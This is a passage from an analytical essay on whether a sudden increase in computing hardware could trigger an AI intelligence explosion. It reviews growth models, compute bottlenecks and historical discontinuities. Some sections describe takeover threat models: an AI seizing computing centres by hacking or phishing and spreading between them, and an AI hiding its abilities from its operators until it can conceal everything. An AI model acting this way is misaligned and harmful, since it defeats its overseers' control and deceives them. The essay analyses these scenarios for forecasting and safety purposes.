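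The faster pace then fades. Dividing both sides of the formula by A gives the growth rate, c × R^λ / A^β, which falls as A rises unless R keeps growing. As an example, suppose the efficiency of algorithms has been tripling every year, and research effort jumps 100-fold and stays at the new level. If β equals λ, the formula gives these results:

| | λ = β = 0.5 | λ = β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up on the first day | 10 times | 4 times |
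| Improvement in the first month | 2.1-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Improvement in the first year | 42-fold | 16-fold |
| Improvement in the second year | 3.4-fold | 4.5-fold |
| Improvement in the third year | 2.1-fold | 2.8-fold |

In the column where λ is 0.5, the first year brings as much progress in algorithms as 3.4 ordinary years. By the third year, progress in both columns is slower than it was before the jump. The growth rate returns to its old level once algorithms are 100^(λ/β) times better, which is 100 times in both columns. That takes about 20 months if λ is 0.5 and 27 months if it is 0.3. The size of the gain therefore depends on the ratio of λ to β, and for a given ratio, the gain arrives sooner when λ is larger.

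An intelligence explosion needs improvements in A to raise R again. They can do so because a more efficient algorithm lets the same processors run more AI researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works through the case in which AI does all the research. R is then C × A, where C is the compute that the AI researchers run on, and the formula becomes

dA/dt = c × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

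Growth keeps accelerating if the exponent of A is greater than 1, which requires λ to be greater than β. Each time A doubles, the larger workforce speeds research up by a factor of 2^λ, but new ideas also become harder to find, which slows it by a factor of 2^β. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, the growth rate rises by 7 per cent with each doubling. If β is 0.6 instead, the growth rate falls by 7 per cent with each doubling, approaching zero.

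Hardware appears in this formula only as C^λ, so a sudden increase in compute speeds up the whole loop but does not affect whether λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.5, β is 0.4 and algorithms start out tripling every year, A reaches infinity after about nine years. A hundredfold jump in compute shortens that to about eleven months. If β is 0.6 instead, the same jump produces a burst of progress and then a slowdown. No real process reaches infinity, and Ord says he is not sure that anybody in the field expects one to, but the formula could be accurate for much of the growth before that point.

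This seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's scenario, in which added hardware raises k from below 1 to above 1. The two are compatible if people still do most of the research when the jump comes. Suppose AI supplies 10 per cent of research effort, people supply the rest, and either can replace the other. A better algorithm then increases only the AI part of the workforce, a tenth of the total, so growth accelerates only if λ times AI's share is greater than β. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, AI's share has to be above 80 per cent. Running a hundred times as many AI researchers raises total effort about elevenfold and AI's share to 92 per cent, which is above the threshold. A jump in hardware can therefore start an explosion in this model, provided that λ was already greater than β.

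### A ceiling on useful research effort

The formula sets no upper limit on how much extra research effort can speed up progress. At λ = 0.5, a trillion times as much effort would make progress a million times as fast. Trammell calls this implausible in a July 2026 article. He argues that, at any moment, research effort adds nothing beyond the amount that the available parallelization technology can divide up, coordinate and put back together.

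If the ceiling is ten times present effort, any larger jump counts as only a tenfold increase, so progress speeds up about 3.2-fold at λ = 0.5 and twofold at λ = 0.3. In the example of a 100-fold jump with λ and β at 0.5, the ceiling reduces the first year's improvement from 42-fold to 7.5-fold.

Trammell gives two reasons for expecting a ceiling. One is that experiments have steps that must run in order, so extra chips let researchers run more experiments at once but don't make any of them shorter. Researchers also can't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model were a single bit, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, and the building needed to store them would be too large for light to cross in the lifetime of the universe.

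The other reason is that a million AI researchers have to coordinate. They are useful only if they make different plans, learn from each other's results, spread themselves over the promising directions and combine what they find. Developers can improve the methods for this, but finding those improvements is itself a research problem with the same limits.

He concedes that switching from human to AI researchers, who may be much easier to coordinate, could cause a large one-time jump in how many can work together. That limit could therefore rise sharply just when it starts to matter. He also lists ways AI could speed up research that don't depend on the number of researchers. For example, each copy could become a better researcher much faster than a person can, and the copies would presumably not leave to found competing companies.

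What happens after the one-time jump depends on how fast parallelization technology goes on improving. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the ceiling never matters, and the standard model is right about whether an explosion occurs.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs, though more slowly.
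- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

He still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. But he complains that the usual evidence for one, especially for its timing, leaves out a quantity that hardly anyone has studied.

Historical data can't supply it because, as Tadepalli's analysis shows, when algorithms and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the data reveal only the ratio of λ to β. The two columns of the table above have the same ratio and would fit the same history equally well, but one has a tenfold speed-up on the first day and the other a fourfold one. The data also come from a period when companies roughly doubled or tripled their staff each year, so they don't show what happens when research effort rises a hundredfold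 in a week.

Trammell proposes an experiment instead. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, cheaper to train. They would measure each group's progress in a fixed time and find the size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much investment can raise that size. It would be hard to distinguish the loss from parallel work from the growing difficulty of the problem, because a larger group also uses up the easy improvements sooner. The experiment is cheap by the standards of AI companies, and its result would replace the guesses used here for λ and the ceiling.

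### Copies and experiments need the same chips

AI researchers have to test their ideas, usually by training or running a model. These experiments compete for chips with the copies of the AI doing the research. An owner who used every chip to run copies would have none left to test their ideas.

How much this matters depends on how well one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce compute by choosing their experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, each needs the other, and extra researchers with a fixed amount of compute for experiments run into a limit. The usual formula for research effort, with equal weight on both inputs, is

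R = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the compute for experiments and L is the amount of research labour, with both set to 1 before the jump. The table shows what happens to R when the number of AI researchers, and so L, rises 100-fold:

| Elasticity of substitution | Half the compute for experiments | The same compute for experiments | 100 times the compute for experiments |
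|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 0.5 times | no change | 100 times |
| 0.7 | 2 times | 3.7 times | 100 times |
| 1 | 7 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2.58 | 34 times | 35 times | 100 times |

The source of the processors therefore matters as much as their number. A company that takes them from its own experiments can expect the results in the "half the compute" column, or worse. Taking them from experiments is also the easiest way to get processors without customers noticing. A merger or a cut in service to the public could supply processors for both the copies and the experiments.

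The highest and lowest values of σ in the table are close to the two estimates in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), the only study that has tried to measure σ for AI companies. Whitfill and Wu collected data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. The more readily companies responded by increasing compute per employee, the more easily compute can replace labour. On this reading of the data, σ is 2.58.

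But the models grew too, and researchers may learn little about a large model from an experiment on a small one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which counts how many experiments a company could afford at nearly the size of the largest training runs. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on these experiments. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding researchers is useless without running more large experiments.

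The two results lead to opposite conclusions about an explosion on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, the condition is again that λ is greater than β. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then produce one.

Both estimates are weak evidence. They rest on 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the split between research and training compute for only one company in one year, from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year. For the same year, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. A constant error in the ratio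 would not matter, but if the true ratio changed a lot over the decade, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) came out four months earlier, so it responds to the general objection and not to these estimates. Epoch had pointed to American manufacturing, where σ is about 0.7. Forethought calculates that at about this value, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could speed up progress at most sixfold, and it finds such a low limit hard to believe. Economists estimate σ from roughly twofold changes in the ratio of workers to capital, and from workers who became more numerous but not smarter or faster.

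Forethought also argues that the scarce input is experiments rather than chips, and that doubling an algorithm's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count, and that these get larger as models do. Forethought answers that over the previous ten years training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet progress in algorithms did not slow down. This is good evidence against a σ of zero, but weaker evidence against a value such as 0.7, because the number of researchers was also rising quickly and may have made up for part of the shortage.

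Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1, in which case the shortage of compute would hardly matter at first but could stop an explosion later. It gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. The objection applies less to the overnight scenario than to this software-only version, as long as the owner uses enough of the new processors for experiments.

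### Tasks that only people can do

Extra copies of an AI don't help with work that none of them can do. Tadepalli notes that in the standard model, enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible, and replaces the single quantity R with a range of tasks, some that AI can do and some that only people can. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one kind only partly makes up for a shortage of another.

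If α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ now measures substitution between tasks, the most research that any amount of compute can produce is

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the human staff could do alone. With Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, this gives:

| Share of research tasks that AI can do | Most research possible, relative to people alone | Pace of progress at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
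| 26% | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 5.9 times | 2.4 times |
| 75% | 35 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 370 times | 19 times |

According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its AI was completing 26 per cent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision. If that figure is a fair estimate of α, unlimited hardware would have made Anthropic's research at most about 50 per cent faster than it would have been without AI. The same hardware would speed up research far more once AI could do 90 per cent of the tasks. The danger from a sudden increase in processors therefore grows as automation advances, even if the number of processors that could be added stays the same.

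### Whether the loop sustains itself

The ratio of λ to β, which researchers call the return to research, determines whether a fully automated loop accelerates. A return of 1.2 means that each doubling of total research effort so far has brought 1.2 doublings of efficiency. Growth accelerates if the return is above 1. Tadepalli compares his own estimate with earlier ones from several fields:

| Field | Central estimate | Range |
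|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision (first estimate) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (second estimate) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli's estimate, mainly from the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1. Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, use returns of 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if AI took over all AI research, the return stayed in this range and nothing else slowed it down, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. At λ = 0.5, a hundredfold jump in research effort would bring the same speed-up immediately. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software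 intelligence explosion be*, estimate a chance of about 60 per cent that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten.

The second condition for an explosion in Tadepalli's model is that AI keeps learning new tasks, because otherwise people would eventually hold up research. He estimates how fast AI does this from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that AI completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli makes assumptions about how research work divides into short and long tasks, and under these each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work left for people. He attributes just under half of the growth in the time horizon to better software and the rest to more compute. The resulting return is 3.45,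 well above the 1 that an explosion requires, but its wide range of 0.60 to 8.22 includes values below 1.

The main doubt is therefore about efficiency. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty in the result, more than knowing all the other inputs together would. His model also leaves out the compute for experiments, so the limit that Whitfill and Wu examined could still apply.

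Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop already sustains itself, with people still doing much of the work. They multiply three quantities, and the loop accelerates if the product is above 1. The first is the return to research, which is about 1 because algorithms and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the effect of algorithms on ability, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The third is how much each extra point raises the productivity of AI research. It has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, for the product to reach 1. Reports from engineers suggest that it has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, which makes the product about 0.6.

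This puts the loop below the threshold, though the margin depends on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If nothing else changed, the return to research would then be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent would already exceed. But research inputs have probably also grown faster than threefold lately, because of the surge in compute for coding agents, which pushes the threshold back up. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the gain per point has been rising.

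Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. As in Amdahl's law, the part of the process that AI does not speed up would soon limit the gain. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary growth spurts, mostly in work that is easy to check. They also point out that AI could become far better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other valuable work, which would reduce the acceleration's effect outside AI companies.

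The quality of AI researchers has improved quickly by one measure. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them, by giving 20 AI models and 24 human experts eight research problems. Participants described each experiment, and a separate AI, the same for everyone, wrote the code and ran it on a single H100 for up to 40 hours in total. The study compared how much computing time each model and the best expert needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the best expert's efficiency (95 per cent confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37), for about a thirtieth of the cost.

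Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. If the trend continues and holds for real AI research, it would raise the probability of an explosion driven by research taste alone from 51 to 88 per cent in one existing forecasting model. However, the models' final scores relative to the experts' results have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Models are reaching an expert's result much sooner, but the best result they can reach is still improving at the old rate. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback and easy checks, which suit AI.

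Every run in this test carried out its experiments one at a time, so an efficiency of 2.3 means less than half the waiting time. Better judgement can therefore save serial time, which a sudden increase in parallel hardware does not provide.

Researchers disagree less about AI's current effect on research than about what full automation would do. Chan and colleagues accept that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough for an explosion, and think newer systems are probably approaching that point. They use returns of up to 1.9, while Tadepalli's estimate is barely above 1 and Cunningham and colleagues assume exactly 1. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, and say that an explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Trammell's argument implies that a return below 1 would rule out an explosion on fixed hardware,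 but that a return well above 1 would not guarantee one, because the ceiling might hold research back long before the feedback ended.

The standard formula treats improvement as continuous, but Ord points out that a real AI has to finish its successor before the successor can start work. He calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that growth cannot become infinitely fast unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential. If every generation took three months and the gains were 2-fold, 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold, the total gain after a year would be more than 30,000-fold. But growth like that would probably end once developers could not shorten the generations any further.

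Training runs for leading models can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests that better algorithms could shorten them step by step, and developers can also improve an existing model repeatedly instead of starting again. A sudden increase in hardware would shorten training more directly if developers used it for the training itself than if they used it to run more AI researchers. By the earlier estimates, 97,000 H100s could repeat GPT-4's four-month training run in four to twelve days. But to keep generations that short, the developer would have to keep training models of about GPT-4's size and give up the gains from larger ones.

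## Whether slightly weaker systems would come first

Premise 3 is that no slightly weaker system has already achieved most of the gain. A weaker system can reduce the effect of a sudden jump only if somebody gave it the hardware and it was good enough for the hardware to make a difference.

### Copying a finished system

AI Impacts considers the argument that, because developing an advanced AI takes years and copying it takes hours, the first such system could become a huge number of systems almost at once, suddenly increasing the total intelligence at work in the world. In a more specific version of the argument, searching for a good design takes much more computing power than training one system, and training takes much more than running it. Anyone with enough hardware to find the design should then have enough to run vast numbers of copies.

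AI Impacts replies that almost every product is expensive to develop and cheap to reproduce, and software especially so. If that were enough to cause discontinuities, they would be everywhere. It gives the example of a new audio player, which can spread to millions of computers. Each computer already has a player that is only slightly worse, so the world's ability to play music hardly changes. People also switch gradually, because what they have already works. A discontinuity requires a new program that is much better than whatever the hardware was running before. Copying then makes the discontinuity larger, but it comes from the improvement in the program.

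This is a good description of a company that replaces one model with the next on the machines that serve its customers. It fits less well when a cluster has just finished a training run. Until then, the cluster's processors were training the new model rather than running a slightly weaker one, so the number of AI workers available to the company does jump when training ends. However, the previous model produced a similar jump when its training ended. By the earlier estimates, a cluster ten times as fast can run about three times as many copies of the largest model it can train. If one generation brings a million copies and the next brings three million, the world will already have had a million copies of the older model when the newer ones arrive.

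The comparison with audio players also assumes that many copies of a slightly worse product are nearly as useful as many copies of a better one. Suppose a company has 1,000 people to supervise its AI researchers and enough chips to run three million copies. If each copy takes up a tenth of a person's time, the staff can supervise 10,000, so the company has little reason to run more and would use most of the chips for something else. If each copy of a better model takes up a thousandth of a person's time, the useful number of copies rises a hundredfold, to a million.

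AI Impacts could answer that a model needing a hundredth of a person's time to supervise would have come in between, and the company would have run 100,000 copies of it. That is true if development passes through this stage slowly enough for somebody to use the model. Copying can therefore turn a modest improvement into a very large one, but the result is sudden only if quality improves quickly around the point where supervision stops limiting the number of copies.

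Adoption can also be fast. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how the World Wide Web quickly went from an obscure technical standard to a household name because computers were already widespread and many had modems. But the web had predecessors on the same machines, including the online services AOL and CompuServe.

Some people have concluded that the safest course is to keep the world's hardware busy with the best available AI, so that no overhang can build up. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects this. It argues that an AI that needed a large share of the world's computing power might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon allowed a thousand smarter AIs to run much faster. Like Byrnes, it points out that people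 need only about 100 watts each, so the power for a one-gigawatt data centre would supply ten million of them. This shows that far more efficient minds are possible, but not that anyone would find them in one step. A slightly weaker AI would presumably have found the easier savings first.

### Insights and thresholds

Researchers debated the same problem in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), a discussion on the Alignment Forum. One participant objected that any AI that became powerful by using a hardware overhang would have had a predecessor with somewhat worse algorithms or training data. That predecessor would have used the same overhang a bit earlier and gained somewhat less from it. The participant found it curious that neither AI Impacts nor the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had used this objection when arguing against a discontinuity.

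The reply was that the hardware might become useful only after a single conceptual insight. In that case, a slightly earlier AI could not exploit the spare hardware if it was built before the insight. If it was built afterward, it would have a sudden advantage over all previous systems and would itself be the discontinuity.

This reply works only if the insight arrives nearly complete. The transformer did not, since its general abilities became widely apparent only after three years of larger models. If a similar discovery were made now, the first rough version would be the weaker predecessor, though it might come only weeks before the dangerous one.

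In the discussion of *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a reader suggested that AI below human level might be unable to use the available resources because it could not read at all. That example now looks wrong, since language models could read long before they could do a researcher's job. But the final step could be a small one. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a wiki article on this family of arguments, imagines an AI with an IQ of 30 that is useless for AI research, and one with an IQ of 35 that can automate one particular part of it. The first project to reach 35 might pull away from the others even though its AI is only slightly better.

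The 2019 discussion had begun with a different threshold. The proposed strategy is for an AI to take over somebody else's computing centre by hacking or phishing, expand into it, and use its increased ability to take over better-defended centres. The proposal treats this as all or nothing. An AI with too low a chance of success would probably get caught and shut down, so hardly any would try, but once the chance is high enough, the strategy works. A slightly weaker AI would then have gained no machines, so the objection about predecessors would not apply.

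A simple model shows how sharp this threshold might be. Let k be the average number of further centres that the AI captures from each one before the owners shut it out. If k is below 1 and stays constant, an AI that starts with one centre ends up with 1/(1 − k) on average:

| Further centres captured from each one (k) | Average total before the AI is stopped |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
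| Above 1 | Can keep growing until it runs out of targets |

The outcome changes enormously around k = 1, but an AI just below that point would still capture many computers. Ten hijacked computing centres would be hard to miss, and the repairs afterwards would lower k for every later AI. The real threshold could be sharper than in this model, because each captured centre is supposed to make the next one easier to take.

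Participants in the discussion raised similar doubts. They argued that slightly less advanced AIs would already have exploited the easiest targets, and that the owners of the first centre might notice before the AI had taken a second. One also predicted that some AIs would be much less cautious than people and would take very risky gambles, and that everyone else could learn from their failures. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 partly fits this prediction, because it came well before any AI could take over the world's computers, though a more careful AI might give no such warning.

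### How often technologies jump

People who expect weaker systems to come first often point to the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) collected data on 38 trends in about 21 areas, such as the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the strength of chess programs. It extended each trend from its previous data point and counted how many years early each advance came. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years.

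Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of more than ten years' progress, and 15 had one of more than a hundred. Many of these jumps interrupted trends that were too irregular to extend with confidence. The researchers identified only ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead. Such jumps made up 1.4 per cent of the new data points in an average trend. These figures probably overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers looked for trends likely to have them.

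The results depended strongly on what the trend measured:

| What the trend measured | Trends | With a jump of over 10 years | With a jump of over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as the size of a ship | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| A technical feature, such as the brightness of a light | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product does its main job | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other measures, including those for whole industries or society | 8 | 1 | 1 |

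Jumps were much less common in measures close to what people wanted from a product. The groups are small and the researchers chose the trends by hand, but the pattern makes sense. Many people work on how well a product serves its main purpose, so they find the intermediate steps, while a single feature may jump because nobody had cared about it before.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) looks at the causes of the ten clearest cases of sudden progress, and several involve a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster and flew further every year after 1903, but they could not compete with ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When two pilots managed it in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liner, so sixteen years of gradual improvement showed up in the Atlantic speed record in one day. If the Wright brothers' first plane had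 had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

Missiles had to produce a jump in speed for a similar reason. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross the ocean only if it starts fast enough, at roughly 7,000 knots for the shortest crossing. The previous record for carrying a weapon across was 288 knots. Someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted this jump. Nuclear weapons also have a threshold, since a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, and the first ones released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives. AI Impacts found no clear evidence of a comparable jump in explosive power per dollar.

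Of the ten cases, the *Great Eastern*, a ship launched in the 1850s, is the most like a sudden increase in processors. Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, made a known kind of machine much bigger. It was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, which put it roughly 400 years ahead of the trend if growth was exponential. But the ship never filled its holds, lost money for years, and was too big for standard repair methods when it hit a rock. Spending far more than others think sensible can break a trend in size, but it does not guarantee a similar jump in usefulness.

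A thousandfold overnight increase in compute equals only about five years of recent growth, too little to count among the study's ten-year jumps, which would take about a millionfold increase. A five-year jump matters little in most technologies, but in AI it could separate a harmless system from a dangerous one. The low rate of large jumps is therefore good evidence against AI leaping a century ahead but weak evidence against a leap of five years. The study's two AI trends have the same limitation. It found no jump of more than ten years in chess programs between 1984 and 2018, and none from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the current boom in AI, although AI Impacts had noted a jump of a little over five years in chess in 2007.

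*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* sorts the historical exceptions by cause. In some, such as nuclear weapons, the technology does nothing until all its parts are in place. In others, few people are trying, so one team can make several breakthroughs before anybody else makes one. Both causes applied to aircraft. So much effort now goes into AI that the second cause is unlikely for the field as a whole, although it could still apply to a neglected algorithm. The first may still apply if general intelligence resembles a nuclear chain reaction, and we can't tell whether it does from how often discontinuities have happened in the past.

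Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper on technical AI safety assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not jump by large amounts relative to inputs such as compute and research effort. This allows for very fast progress in calendar time, because the inputs might grow very fast, and it allows for the overnight scenario, in which compute jumps. In that scenario, the assumption would imply that the system's new abilities are roughly what anyone would expect from a thousand times the compute, and that the developers could have encountered them earlier by adding hardware in smaller amounts.

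### Yudkowsky and Christiano

Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" makes the best-known case that weaker systems would come first. He argues that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have a slightly worse one, which would change the world almost as much. He predicts that world output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year, so the world would already be in upheaval when the more powerful AI arrived.

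Christiano expects slightly weaker systems to come first because many companies want useful AI, and companies pursuing the same goal tend to find cheaper, slightly worse ways of reaching it before better ones. Like AI Impacts, he gives little weight to the gap between apes and humans, because evolution did not select for usefulness, which is what engineers aim for. AI Impacts found the fewest jumps in the measures closest to a product's purpose, which supports his argument.

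Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) contains Yudkowsky's point-by-point reply to the essay and a conversation between the two. He accepts that weaker versions of a technology nearly always exist. For example, the first nuclear pile in Chicago was almost critical an hour before it became critical. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but these were not aeroplanes that flew at a fifth of the speed. But he rejects the inference from similar technology to similar effects. He says chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain design but less than 10 per cent of humans' effect on the environment. He also asks for an example of a cryptocurrency that, a year before Bitcoin, had all but one of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

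One of his examples explains how a weaker AI could exist without anybody noticing what it could do. Suppose an AI can hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions from its operators. If it understands that they would catch it, it does nothing suspicious. An AI that can hide everything does act, so a small difference in ability completely changes the behaviour. This fills a gap in the argument about hijacked computing centres, which didn't explain why weaker AIs wouldn't already have tried, failed and been noticed.

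Yudkowsky also argues that the slightly worse AI may not have produced the exciting result that persuades a company's board to spend $100 million on scaling it up. In one of his sketches, an AI improves the design of its successor, and the excited developers give the new version ten times as much GPU time. The process produces something deeply general only after this increase, and the resulting system realises that it should hide its abilities. Its predecessor had almost all the same code but never got the extra GPU time. Yudkowsky stresses that this is one possible path, chosen to show that a precursor with 95 per cent of the code need not have had 95 per cent of the effect.

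For mainstream AI, the record since 2021 favours Christiano on this point, because boards did scale up the weaker systems. By mid-2025 OpenAI was spending about $13 billion a year on compute, 130 times the sum in Yudkowsky's example, on models far short of the one he describes. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for a new algorithm from a small team, or for a system that a company keeps internal and has given few machines. It is strongest for abilities that the AI itself hides, because no amount of investment in the weaker version would reveal them.

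The two also disagree about evolution. Yudkowsky says the human case shows that a small addition to a chimpanzee's brain can make it capable of a huge range of new tasks, regardless of what evolution was optimizing for. Responding to AI Impacts in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, he says he doesn't find it intuitive that the rapid improvement of human ancestors can be discounted because evolution was optimizing for something else. But he grants that current training methods, which learn many shallow patterns from enormous amounts of data, follow a path somewhat closer to the one Christiano expects. Language models have indeed become useful in many fields while still making mistakes that no expert would make.

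World output is a poor way to decide between them. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow adoption to keep weaker AI from having much effect on the economy, so growth would look ordinary until the end. Ordinary growth would also fit the view that no powerful AI is close. A weaker AI could also take most of the gain within AI research, which is what matters for premise 3, while barely affecting economic statistics.

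### Progress can be continuous and still very fast

Even if Christiano is right that weaker systems come first, they may not come much earlier. In his Planned Obsolescence post, Davidson says he does not particularly expect a break in the trend of AI progress. But he says that once an AI is as good at AI research as the average OpenAI researcher, OpenAI could go from hundreds of researchers to tens of millions, a factor of 100,000. His best guess is that AI would be able to overthrow humanity less than a year later.

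*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports Davidson's estimate that it will take about three years to go from AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI will follow within another year. The review compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is at nearly the same height as the point a millimetre away, but the slope is still dangerously steep.

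Developers also release AI at intervals. If progress became ten times as fast, a rival that would have been a year behind would be about five weeks behind. A company that takes three months to train each new model would put 30 months of progress at the old rate into every release, and the next weaker system in public use would be that far behind. People outside the company would see large jumps even if the underlying trend were smooth.

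According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, both camps expect extremely rapid progress once AI reaches roughly human level, and they mainly disagree about what happens before that. The disagreement still matters for premise 3. If AI speeds up research gradually, several companies will probably have strong systems when the fast period begins, and each will already have put its spare hardware to use. If the speed-up begins suddenly, only one company may have it, along with a large stock of processors previously used for less valuable work.

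### Two measurements from 2026

Recent AI progress looks smooth or abrupt depending on the measure. The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the trend of about 14 that Epoch AI reports since September 2024. Scores rose more abruptly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September, on the version the foundation uses for like-for-like comparisons.

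Steady improvement can produce both patterns, as the earlier arithmetic of long tasks suggests. Imagine a puzzle that takes 100 correct steps, and a model whose mistakes become less common by the same factor every three months:

| | Mistakes per step | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 0.6% |
| After three months | 1.6% | 20% |
| After six months | 0.5% | 61% |

ARC-AGI-3 does not work exactly like this, but on any test where small mistakes add up, scores will stay near zero for a long stretch, climb steeply, then level off near 100 per cent. An index that combines many tests of different difficulty stays smooth because their scores climb at different times. Test designers also look for tasks that are easy for people and almost impossible for current AI, so scores on a new test are likely to start at the bottom of the climb. Developers may then work on the test because it is prominent.

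The software around a model can matter as much as the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one set-up and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with another that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. A weaker predecessor may therefore have had abilities that nobody saw because it lacked the right software.

The index is evidence against premise 3 for general ability. At 15 points a year, a system five points weaker than the leader appears about four months earlier, and by 2026 its owner would have devoted a great deal of hardware to it. Four months may not be enough if a takeoff depends on one ability that improves as steeply as the ARC-AGI-3 scores did, such as running a research project without supervision or taking over well-defended computers, because a system from four months earlier might have very little of that ability. Even on ARC-AGI-3, though, a rival company's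 model had reached 30 per cent about six weeks before Astra reached 62.7 per cent.

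## Scaling up in steps and testing at each one

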